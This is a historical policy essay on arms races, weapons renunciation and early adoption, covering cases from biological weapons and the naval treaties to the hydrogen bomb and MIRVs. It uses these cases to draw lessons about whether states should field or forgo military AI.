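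New technology may also affect the risk of war differently from a larger army. Samuel Huntington argued in a 1958 essay, which the Federation of American Scientists reprinted in *End of the Arms Race* (1987), that a race to build more of the same weapons was more likely to end in war than a race to invent better ones. A state can win a race in numbers by outspending its rival, but in a race to invent, each new weapon gives the rival a chance to catch up. Military AI looks more like a race to invent, since models spread within months, although mass production of drones could turn part of it into a race in numbers. Huntington was not writing about weapons that react to each other in seconds, and budget figures don't measure that danger either.

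The most serious gap is that the studies do not separately count cases in which only one state was arming. A government deciding whether to abstain alone would need that count. The studies compare pairs of states that both built up quickly with all other pairs, which include some in which neither state was arming and some in which only one was. The low rates of war in the right-hand column of the table therefore offer some support for mutual restraint, but they do not show that a state would be safe if it held back while its rival armed.

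Crescenzi and Diehl urged researchers to rely less on military spending data. For AI, better data would record when each force began using a system, for what purpose, and what happened in that force's later disputes. Few states have used frontier models in war, and only for a short time, so it may be decades before there are enough disputes to analyze.

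## What happened when states gave up or limited a weapon?

Individual cases give a better idea of what happens to a state that holds back while its rival arms than statistics on arms races, which cannot settle the question. For each case, one can ask whether the state acted alone or with its rivals, whether anyone could verify the restraint, what the rivals did, and whether the restrained state was less safe afterwards. The cases below are famous ones, not a representative sample, and we cannot know what would have happened if the states had decided differently.

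### The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and keep only defensive research. No rival had promised anything in return. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities.

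A month before the announcement, the staff of the National Security Council summarised the options for the president's advisers. They wrote that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict or confine the effects. An attack would take time to notice, and a counterattack would take more time to make anyone ill. In an all-out nuclear war, biological weapons would probably add nothing. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Agents that only incapacitate people might help in a first strike on a poorly equipped enemy that could not hit back. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, favoured research for defence only.

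In the same review, the United States treated chemical weapons differently. It had about 30,000 tons of them, and the Defense Secretary's office wanted to keep the ability to retaliate because nerve agents act fast and a chemical counterattack would force an enemy in Europe to fight in masks and heavy clothing. The United States therefore gave up biological weapons, which it thought nearly useless, and kept chemical ones, which it thought might be useful. This selective abstention sacrificed little security because nuclear weapons already deterred the attacks that biological weapons might have deterred.

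### The Soviet programme after the 1972 convention

Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text and removed two of Britain's provisions, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

At the end of 1971, while the treaty was taking shape, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian organisation. Seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. In *Biohazard*, his memoir of working in the programme, Alibek calls it the largest and most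 advanced in the world. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made American officials suspicious, but the West did not learn the programme's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme even though its commanders had doubts much like the American ones. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, the older programme had achieved so little by the late 1960s that commanders considered closing it. He credits its revival mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with influence over the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science had fallen far behind, and used its military potential to get it. General Yefim Smirnov, who had run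 the weapons programme since the 1950s, wanted to save it. By Glaser's test, this looks like suboptimal arming driven by people with a stake in the weapon. However, the Soviet documents on the decision remain secret, so Zilinskas had to rely on interviews and inference.

Smirnov probably told his colleagues that the Americans had lied and had moved their work to companies and universities. The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief until mid-1971 by using a double agent to send Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concluded that these reports did not cause the Soviet decision to violate the convention. A book he had written with Zilinskas suggested that false beliefs about the United States may have led Moscow to expand its anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*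 (2012). Both claims could be true if the beliefs influenced what the Soviet programme made but not whether it existed. The United States had in fact stopped, but it had no good way to prove this because the treaty allowed no inspections.

### Did Soviet cheating make the United States less safe?

The Soviet Union never attacked the United States with its biological weapons, and would have struggled to. It had sprayers for medium bombers and bombs that scattered small bomblets, but neither could reach the United States beyond Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for reports of Soviet biological warheads on intercontinental missiles. An American stock of anthrax would have added little to deterrence, because the United States could already answer a major attack with nuclear weapons.

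The danger to its allies and to its soldiers abroad was greater. Western Europe and China were within range. Zilinskas suggests that in a war with limited use of nuclear weapons, Soviet forces could have made the defenders of ports and airfields ill, then captured the sites intact. NATO was poorly prepared for such an attack. No such war happened, so the absence of harm partly reflects good luck.

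Even in that war, the lack of intelligence would have hurt the United States more than the lack of weapons. If Washington had known what the Soviet Union was making, it could have prepared vaccines, drugs and masks, all of which the convention allowed. The United States was therefore somewhat less safe because the Soviet Union cheated undetected, but probably not because it had given up its own weapons.

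Cheating hurt the Soviet Union too. The Sverdlovsk leak killed more than 60 of its people, and the distrust has outlasted the Soviet state. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed to let foreigners visit military sites, but talks on the visits collapsed in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the State Department was still complaining that nobody had verified that China had ended its past programme.

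As in this case, a state can easily conceal military AI. A pharmaceutical institute could hide a weapons laboratory, and an ordinary data centre can run targeting software. But armed forces expect AI to be useful. A rival's secret software for finding mobile missile launchers could greatly change the military balance, which secret anthrax barely affected.

### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

In 1921 the main naval powers were preparing for a new battleship race. Japan had raised its naval budget nearly fivefold in four years, and Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, but all the powers were short of money. At a conference in Washington that November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many of those they had, and fix the size of their fleets.

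The resulting treaty set a 5:5:3 ratio for the capital ship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan. The U.S. Navy gives the limits as 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 300,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five governments also limited aircraft carriers. They did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, but no cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches.

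Japan had wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60% because its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. At 70%, the American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's, and at 60% it would be 67% stronger. Japan accepted 60% because the other powers agreed not to build new fortifications on many Pacific islands. According to a history of the treaties published by the U.S. Naval Institute, this meant an American fleet would have to fight near Japan without a well-equipped base nearby.

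The powers could count one another's battleships without inspectors because battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreigners can watch. A ship's weight was harder to check, and several Japanese heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit.

For five years the arrangement worked well. Navies scrapped the ships they had promised to, and finance ministers cut naval budgets. Some of the savings would have come anyway. Costlow (2022) points out in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that since 1919 Britain had budgeted on the assumption that it would fight no great war for ten years. Japan's navy minister, Tomosaburō Katō, had already concluded that his country could not afford its planned fleet.

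Competition moved to the ships that the treaty left open. Japan built fast, heavily armed cruisers in place of the battleships it could not have. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed because the Americans and British could not agree on the number, size and guns of cruisers. Negotiators in London reached a compromise in 1930. Japan would be allowed almost 70% of the American tonnage in the smaller types of warship overall, but only slightly more than 60% in heavy cruisers. The United States would delay finishing its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so until then Japan would in practice have a better ratio than the agreed figure.

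The compromise satisfied the diplomats but split Japan. Admiral Kanji Katō, no relation of the navy minister, had opposed the 60% ratio since 1922. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi overruled him, arguing that Japan would lose an arms race. Soon after the treaty's approval, an assassin shot Hamaguchi, who later died. Katō's supporters gradually drove the treaty's defenders out of senior naval posts. By 1935 Japan was demanding equality with the United States and Britain. Both refused, and on 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out of the last conference. The main limits expired at the end of that year.

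### Did the treaties buy peace or weaken those who kept them?

According to the U.S. Naval Institute's account, historians now generally agree that the treaties improved relations and saved money, although naval officers kept competing on ship design. On this reading, the signatories avoided a battleship race for about 14 years, until Japan withdrew and a race began that ended in war within six years.

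Costlow, a former Pentagon adviser on nuclear policy, argues that the naval treaties helped weaken the countries that observed them. The United States and Britain often built less than they were allowed, partly because politicians expected further cuts and did not want to pay for ships they might soon have to scrap. American construction lagged behind Japan's between 1921 and 1938. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper warned that the US Navy would be stronger than Japan's after the following autumn, which gave Japan a reason to attack before then.

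This is good evidence that the United States rearmed too late, but weaker evidence against the treaties, which did not require anyone to build less than the limit. Costlow also argues that arms control mostly confirms choices governments have already made. If so, Congress might have spent just as little without a treaty. The Japanese paper also implies that an earlier American build-up might have either deterred Japan or brought its attack forward. In 1934 Roosevelt had persuaded Congress to approve more than 100 ships, and Japan's leaders chose war partly because they could see their rival growing stronger.

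Accepting limits did not always weaken a state. Tomosaburō Katō told his colleagues that the naval ratio would tie down countries that could otherwise build far more than Japan. When Japan abandoned the limits, it freed American shipyards to build more than its own could match. The limits also encouraged useful experiments. The US Navy turned two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers and put more effort into aviation and long-range submarines, all of which mattered more in the Pacific war than a few more battleships would have.

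A limit on military AI could shift competition in the same way. If states banned autonomous weapons, they might invest in software that selects the target and prompts an officer to press a button. Such software would comply with the wording of the ban, as cruisers built to the maximum size complied with the naval treaties, but it would leave the officer little time to think. The limit would also be much harder to check than the naval ones, because software cannot be counted like battleships.

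### Sweden decides against the bomb

Sweden began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in 1954 its top military commander publicly recommended acquiring them. Planners later considered acquiring about 100 small weapons to use against a Soviet invasion, mainly on harbours and landing forces. Sweden had uranium, reactors and capable engineers, so the plan was realistic.

Sweden's politicians postponed a decision on whether to build an atomic bomb for years, and the ruling Social Democrats were divided. Meanwhile, the military came to see that the bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces, which Sweden would need in any war. A small arsenal might also attract a Soviet nuclear strike. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check their nuclear materials.

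The Soviet Union did not reduce its forces in response. In 1981 one of its submarines ran aground near a Swedish naval base, probably with nuclear torpedoes on board. But it never attacked Sweden, which kept a large army and air force and could hope for American help in a major war. Sweden went more than half a century without its own bomb or a formal alliance, and spent the money it saved on conventional weapons. It joined NATO in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That decision can be read as proof that a country without the bomb eventually needs an ally with one.

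Sweden's choice is a useful model for military AI because the country gave up its nuclear weapons programme but kept the expertise. For years it kept the option of changing its mind, and it still had reactors and scientists afterwards. A state that declines to field an autonomous weapon can also keep its laboratories, run exercises and study how to defend against other countries' systems. A software programme may be quicker to restart than a bomb programme if the state still has trained staff and suitable data.

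### Ukraine and the Soviet warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil, along with a larger number of short-range ones. The short-range weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the rest in exchange for fuel for its power stations and other aid. Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum that December to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The last warheads left in 1996.

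After Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, many people concluded that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear weapons. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), the political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued for keeping them because he expected Russia to be a lasting threat and doubted that the West would defend Ukraine.

It is less clear whether Ukraine had a deterrent to give up. Its forces had physical custody of the missiles, but Moscow held the launch codes, so Ukraine might have been able to block a launch but not order one. The long-range missiles were also designed to hit the United States, so they were awkward to use against a neighbour. Warheads need regular servicing, and Ukraine had no plant that could make or rebuild them.

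Unlike most countries seeking a bomb, Ukraine already had uranium, reactors, nuclear scientists and a factory that had built Soviet long-range missiles. Given time, its engineers could probably have bypassed the codes or reused the nuclear material. *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), Mariana Budjeryn's history of the decision, argues that independent control was technically possible but would have done Ukraine serious political and economic harm. Ukraine's economy was collapsing, and it needed recognition and money from the same Western governments that insisted it disarm. Russia might also have attacked before Ukraine had a usable arsenal.

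If Ukraine had gained control of a working nuclear arsenal, the weapons would most plausibly have deterred the march on Kyiv in 2022, because that attack threatened the state's survival. They might not have stopped the seizure of Crimea, which Russian troops without insignia completed within weeks and with almost no fighting. So Ukraine probably lost some future security by disarming, but much less than a country that already controlled such an arsenal would have lost.

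The terms of the exchange were part of the problem. Ukraine handed its warheads to the country it had most reason to fear and received political promises that no one had a clear duty to enforce. It also neglected its other defences, and in March 2014 its acting defence minister said only about 6,000 of its ground troops were ready for combat. Sweden, by contrast, had strengthened its conventional forces.

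The closest parallel to Ukraine in military AI is a state that depends on software another country controls. If the supplier can shut down a model or refuse updates, the buyer may possess the model without controlling it, as Ukraine did with the nuclear warheads on its territory. A state that gives up such a system loses less than it appears to. But a model is much easier to copy than a warhead, so a state can surrender its official copy and secretly keep another.

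### Blinding lasers and Tokugawa firearms

In October 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The agreement has no inspectors. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser around the same time, and China, which had recently displayed a portable blinding weapon for sale, joined the ban. No large-scale use has been confirmed since.

States gave up very little when they banned blinding lasers, because bullets usually stop an enemy more reliably. They kept lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people. Because armies still use lasers for these purposes, some violations are hard to prove. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from near a Chinese base in Djibouti had injured the eyes of two American airmen, and China denied responsibility. A narrow ban on one harmful use of AI could similarly let armies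 keep other uses, but it would be harder to agree on if armies valued the banned use.

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868) seems to have gone much further. Portuguese traders had introduced guns in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then deliberately returned to the sword. The government restricted gunmaking, and the samurai disliked a weapon that let a barely trained peasant kill an expert swordsman.

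Historians have heavily criticised this account. The shogunate and the regional lords kept their guns, and the government used them to crush the Shimabara rebellion in 1637 and 1638. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), found that guns were widespread in the countryside, where farmers used them against animals that ate their crops. Japan did not renounce guns, but it had little need to develop them after it stopped fighting large wars.

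The shoguns also faced no strong foreign rival nearby and could control their rivals at home. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan was far behind in steamships and artillery and soon had to accept unequal treaties. Restraint had been safe as long as no better-armed country took an interest in Japan. A government deciding about military AI today has no such isolation, so the case offers little support for giving up the technology permanently.

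### When restraint was cheap

Three features of a weapon help explain the results: how easily a state can hide it, how much it overlaps with civilian technology, and how useful armed forces think it is.

| | Can a state hide it? | Civilian overlap | Perceived military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Easily | Large | Low in the United States, disputed in the Soviet Union |
| Battleships | Hardly at all | Small | Very high |
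| A Swedish bomb | With difficulty under inspection | Reactors and uranium | Disputed |
| Blinding lasers | Easily | Large | Low |
| AI for choosing targets | Easily | Large | High |
| Automated nuclear launch | Easily | Small | Low for a state with secure forces |

Blinding lasers and American biological weapons were easy to hide, but they seemed to have little value, so states gave up little by banning them. States limited battleships, which they valued highly, because they could see what their rivals were building. Targeting software is both valued and easy to hide, and none of these cases shows that a state can safely give up such a weapon on trust. Automated nuclear launch is closer to biological weapons, because a state with secure forces has little use for it.

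States can misjudge a weapon's value, however. In 1922 most admirals thought battleships would decide the next war, but by the end of that war carriers had displaced them. The United States judged the value of biological weapons with little intelligence on what other countries were doing, and nobody knew what genetic engineering might achieve. Officials who expect AI to transform warfare could be overestimating it, while a use that seems worthless today may become valuable with a better model. A government that abstains should therefore review its decision as the technology changes, as Sweden did for more than a decade before making its choice permanent.

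The state's other defences mattered at least as much as the weapon. The United States had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, and Sweden had a strong air force. Ukraine gave up its warheads with no ally obliged to fight for it and then let its army decay. The United States was slow to build the ships the naval treaties allowed. A state that declines to use autonomous weapons would be similarly exposed if it also neglected jammers, air defences and network repair.

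## What happened when states adopted a new weapon quickly, or too late?

The five cases below, which run from 1866 to the 1970s, give support to both advocates and critics of fast adoption. Some armies lost because they kept an old weapon too long, while some new weapons gave their first owner an advantage for a few years and then threatened it as much as anyone else. A new weapon usually looks like a success at first, so the adopter's position five to ten years later, after its rivals have had time to respond, is a better test.

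### Austria's rifles in 1866

In 1866 Prussia and Austria went to war over which would dominate the German states. On 3 July their armies met near Königgrätz in Bohemia. The Prussian infantry carried the needle gun, a rifle that loaded from the rear of the barrel and could fire about five rounds a minute. The Austrians still rammed powder and bullet down the muzzle. *From the Lorenz Gun of Königgrätz to the Ordnance Weapon M1895* explains that this was slower and that a soldier had to stand up from cover to do it. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Austria lost about 43,000 men, around half as prisoners, and Prussia lost about 9,000.

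Austria had plenty of warning about the needle gun. Prussia adopted it in 1841, and Austrian troops fought beside Prussian ones in Denmark in 1864. But Emperor Franz Joseph and many of his officers feared that men who could fire quickly would waste their ammunition, according to a historian quoted by the website Weapons and Warfare. The worry had some basis, since wagons had to bring up every cartridge, but it led them to treat rapid fire, the gun's main strength, as a fault.

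The rifle was one of several causes of the defeat. Austria's rifle had the longer range, but its soldiers fired only 20 practice rounds a year, so few could shoot accurately, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Austrian Troops*. The army had no level of command between the brigade and the corps, and expanding from seven corps to ten for the war left it disorganised. Its artillery was better than Prussia's and drove back the first attack. But General Ludwig Benedek did not follow up with his cavalry, and a second Prussian attack that afternoon decided the battle. With modern rifles and the same generals, Austria might still have lost, though probably with fewer casualties.

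Prussia's lead in rifles was brief. Within days of Königgrätz, armies all over Europe were rushing to buy breech-loaders. When Prussia fought France in 1870, the French had a rifle with three times the needle gun's range, and this time Prussians died charging it. Prussia still won, largely because it had replaced its artillery, its weak point in 1866, with better guns. Five years after Königgrätz, it led a united Germany and was much stronger than before. Austria had lost Venetia and its influence in Germany but kept its independence.

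### HMS Dreadnought

The Royal Navy completed HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns, while most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. It was so clearly superior that sailors began to call all older battleships "pre-dreadnoughts".

Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, had several reasons for building Dreadnought. Longer-ranged torpedoes were forcing fleets to fight further apart, where only the heaviest guns counted. Crews could also correct their aim more easily if all the big guns were the same size, because they could tell from the splashes how far off their shots were. Fisher also expected, on good evidence, that other navies would soon build such a ship. In 1905 the US Congress had authorised two battleships armed with only big guns, and Japan had started building a ship designed for twelve 12-inch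 guns before Britain started Dreadnought.

Dreadnought also hurt Britain by making all older battleships less valuable, since Britain owned far more of them than any other country. Sir Frederick Richards, who had held Fisher's post in the 1890s, complained that the navy had in effect scrapped its own fleet. Fisher's supporters could answer that Britain would have lost its old lead as soon as any country built such a ship, and that it had the shipyards to outbuild its rivals.

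They were right about that. Germany had to redesign its battleships and did not begin its first dreadnoughts until 1907. It also had to widen the Kiel Canal so that the new ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea, and it did not finish until June 1914. From 1908 it started four large ships a year. British ministers then feared that Germany was secretly building even faster and might have 21 dreadnoughts by 1912. They ordered eight ships in a single year, but Germany turned out to have only about half as many as they had feared. When war came in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, by a common count, and its fleet could blockade the German coast.

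Britain therefore kept its superiority, though at a high price. Its naval budget rose from roughly £31 million in 1906 to about £50 million in 1914.

Historians still dispute how far this race contributed to the war. It turned British opinion against Germany and brought Britain closer to France. In 1912 the French concentrated their battleships in the Mediterranean and the British concentrated theirs at home, which gave Britain a moral obligation, if not a legal one, to protect the French coast. But Britain had in practice won the race by 1912, when Germany began shifting money to its army, and relations between the two countries then improved a little. The war itself began with a crisis in the Balkans. The naval race therefore helps explain which side Britain took more than why the war started.

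Germany had begun its naval build-up in 1898, so Dreadnought did not create the rivalry either. Glaser classed that build-up as suboptimal, and the result supports him. Germany spent heavily, never caught up, and helped turn Britain, the strongest naval power, into an enemy.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than most American officials expected. Edward Teller and several other physicists wanted the United States to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones, and designers can make it larger by adding fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, told President Truman that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations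 of the United States, 1949*.

The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of leading scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, though they gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. They objected because using the weapon would kill civilians on an enormous scale. Six wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. They argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon, and thought the United States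 could very likely detect a test by anyone who broke it.

In the same report, the committee called for more bomb material, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and research on using a little fusion fuel to make atomic bombs more efficient. It was therefore recommending that a state abstain from one weapon while remaining heavily armed.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the question for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, but not what the United States would lose if they built it first. When the advisers said the Russians could, he concluded that he had no choice. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described the meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

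The physicist Herbert York later tried to answer that question in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He began with the tests that actually took place:

- November 1952: the United States exploded a 10-megaton device (equal to 10 million tons of TNT) that used liquid fuel and was far too bulky to serve as a weapon.
- August 1953: the Soviet Union tested a bomb of a few hundred kilotons that got only part of its energy from fusion.
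- March 1954: the United States tested a 15-megaton design that it could readily adapt for aircraft.
- November 1955: the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb, of a few megatons.

York then imagined that Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union tests its hydrogen bomb on the same date as in reality. The American crash programme begins only after the August 1953 test, but moves faster than the real one because computers have improved and the smaller fusion experiments have continued. York estimated that this programme would succeed between September 1955 and April 1956, so the United States would have been at most about five months behind. Building a large stock of bombs after a first test takes years, and American factories could produce more than Soviet ones. Meanwhile, the United States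 would have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, tested in 1952, for any target that needed a very large explosion.

York thought an even later Soviet test, in 1957 or 1958, was more likely. The American explosion of 1952 had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues. Without that explosion, they would have had less reason to look for a better design.

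York was arguing with hindsight. Nobody in January 1950 knew how to make the bomb work, so nobody could have calculated how long it would take to catch up. But his conclusion does not depend on Soviet goodwill, because his worst case already assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen such restraint as a trick or as weakness.

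Bundy found York persuasive on the technical question but not the political one. He thought no president could have survived a Soviet breakthrough that followed his own decision to hold back, and that Truman chose correctly between the options put to him. He thought the mistake was that nobody offered Truman a third option, an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs. Neither side could be sure of having a working bomb without a test, and each could detect the other's tests from outside its borders. Bundy pointed out that nobody had tried to reach such an agreement, though he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted one.

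Truman's decision gave the United States a lead of about three years. By 1960 the lead was gone, and Americans lived under the threat of bombs hundreds of times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union began its own programme at about the same time as the United States, so this threat would probably have arisen even if Truman had waited. But his haste did little to protect the country from it.

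### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence analysts soon warned that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 such missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, attacked President Eisenhower for letting a "missile gap" open. Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret flights over Soviet territory, but he could not publish them.

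The missile gap was in America's favour. The first Soviet missile was huge and took hours to fuel, and the Soviet Union deployed only four. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of the country, American analysts cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25.

By then Kennedy was president and had already sped up missile production. The correction did not reverse the build-up, and the American force grew to 1,054 intercontinental missiles. Henry Kissinger, later President Nixon's national security adviser, recalled that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the Soviet Union had only 60 to 70 truly strategic weapons, against about 2,000 American ones. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) gives these figures.

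Nixon believed this superiority decided the crisis, but it may also have helped cause it. Most historians think the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent missiles to Cuba partly because he had so few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, so he might have sent them even if the two arsenals had been closer in size.

After the crisis, the Soviet Union rapidly built its own missiles. By 1970 it had more than 1,250 modern intercontinental missiles, according to Soviet records in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008). Washington had learned nine years earlier that it was far ahead, but it was now behind in this kind of missile. The Soviet Union might have sought equality in any case, but the rapid American buildup widened the gap it had to close and gave it a strong reason to start.

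### Several warheads on one missile

The United States stopped adding missiles and began adding warheads. Its new missiles carried multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. Above the atmosphere, the front of the missile releases the warheads one after another, each toward a different target. Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported that the land-based version, Minuteman III, would carry up to three. The first Minuteman IIIs entered service in 1970.

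The Pentagon had good reasons for wanting MIRVs. They were a cheap way to add firepower and could overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Kissinger also saw them as a counterweight to the 200 to 300 new long-range missiles the Soviet Union was deploying each year.

MIRVs were dangerous because they gave an advantage to whichever side fired first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use all 100 missiles to destroy 50. With three warheads per missile, it could attack every silo with 67 missiles and keep 33. With ten, it would need only 20 missiles.

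Some officials anticipated this. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, proposed in 1969 that both countries stop where they were. Senator Edward Brooke called for a pause in testing. Satellites or radar could probably have monitored a pause, but once a missile was finished, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads it carried. Kissinger advised Nixon against a pause because it would limit his options.

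In 1970 the United States offered to ban MIRVs, but only if the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at its air-defence sites and dismantled early warning radars. The arms control expert Michael Krepon argues in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) that the White House wanted a proposal Moscow would refuse, so that it could look reasonable to Congress. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. That removed one of the main reasons for having MIRVs, but deployment continued.

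Kissinger was confident that America's technological advantage would last. In 1974, four years after the first American deployment, the Soviet Union fielded its own MIRVs and began adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. By the end of the decade, its land-based MIRVed missiles alone carried more than 3,000 warheads, compared with about 2,200 on all American land-based missiles in the mid-1970s. Soviet missiles were larger, and the biggest carried eight warheads and later ten, so the Soviet Union could make better use of MIRVs than the United States could.

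In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Five years later he told senators that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. Krepon is not fully convinced by this regret, because Kissinger had warned Nixon in a July 1970 memorandum that Soviet MIRVs would one day threaten American silos. Kissinger also blamed later events, pointing out in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had offered a lower limit in 1974 than the one the two governments eventually negotiated.

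By the late 1970s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union could soon destroy 90% of America's land-based missile force with 210 of its 1,400 missiles, a danger they called the "window of vulnerability". An outside panel known as Team B had pushed the CIA towards worst-case estimates of Soviet accuracy, and the panel's allies later took senior posts under President Reagan, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*. Fear of this window helped justify a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences in space.

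Soviet archives have since shown that American analysts overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Halving a warhead's miss distance increases its effectiveness against a hardened silo about as much as making it eight times as powerful, so small errors in estimating accuracy matter a great deal. American analysts thought that half of the improved Soviet warheads would land within 220 to 280 metres of the target, but in Soviet tests the distance was 350 to 400 metres. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the ability that American intelligence thought it had ten years earlier. The United States also kept its lead in total warheads, and its submarines and bombers could have retaliated even if it had lost every silo.

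MIRVs therefore left the United States worse off, but less so than it believed at the time. It faced thousands of extra warheads and a somewhat greater threat to its silos, and it spent heavily on a danger it had exaggerated. The Soviets also feared American missiles. Former Soviet officials told interviewers that the missiles looked to them like first-strike weapons because the American silos stood close together and had little protection, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

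### When did moving early help?

| Adopter and weapon | Time before the main rival had an equivalent | Adopter's position five to ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, needle gun | Within four years of the 1866 war | Much stronger, after winning two wars |
| Britain, Dreadnought | About three years | Still superior at sea, at a higher cost |
| United States, hydrogen bomb | About three years | Exposed to Soviet hydrogen bombs, as it probably would have been anyway |
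| United States, intercontinental missiles | Less than ten years | Slightly behind in numbers |
| United States, MIRVs | Four years | Facing more warheads, with its silos in more danger |

Prussia's lead after 1866 lasted three or four years, as did three of the other leads, so the length of a lead does not explain which states ended up safer. Prussia used its lead to win a war in seven weeks. The United States had no war in which it wanted to use hydrogen bombs during its lead from 1952 to 1955.

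Britain did well for a different reason. It had more shipyards than Germany and was willing to pay for more ships, so it could stay ahead after Germany copied the design. MIRVs suited the Soviet Union better than the United States because Soviet missiles were bigger. Before adopting a weapon, a state should therefore ask which side will make better use of it once both have it.

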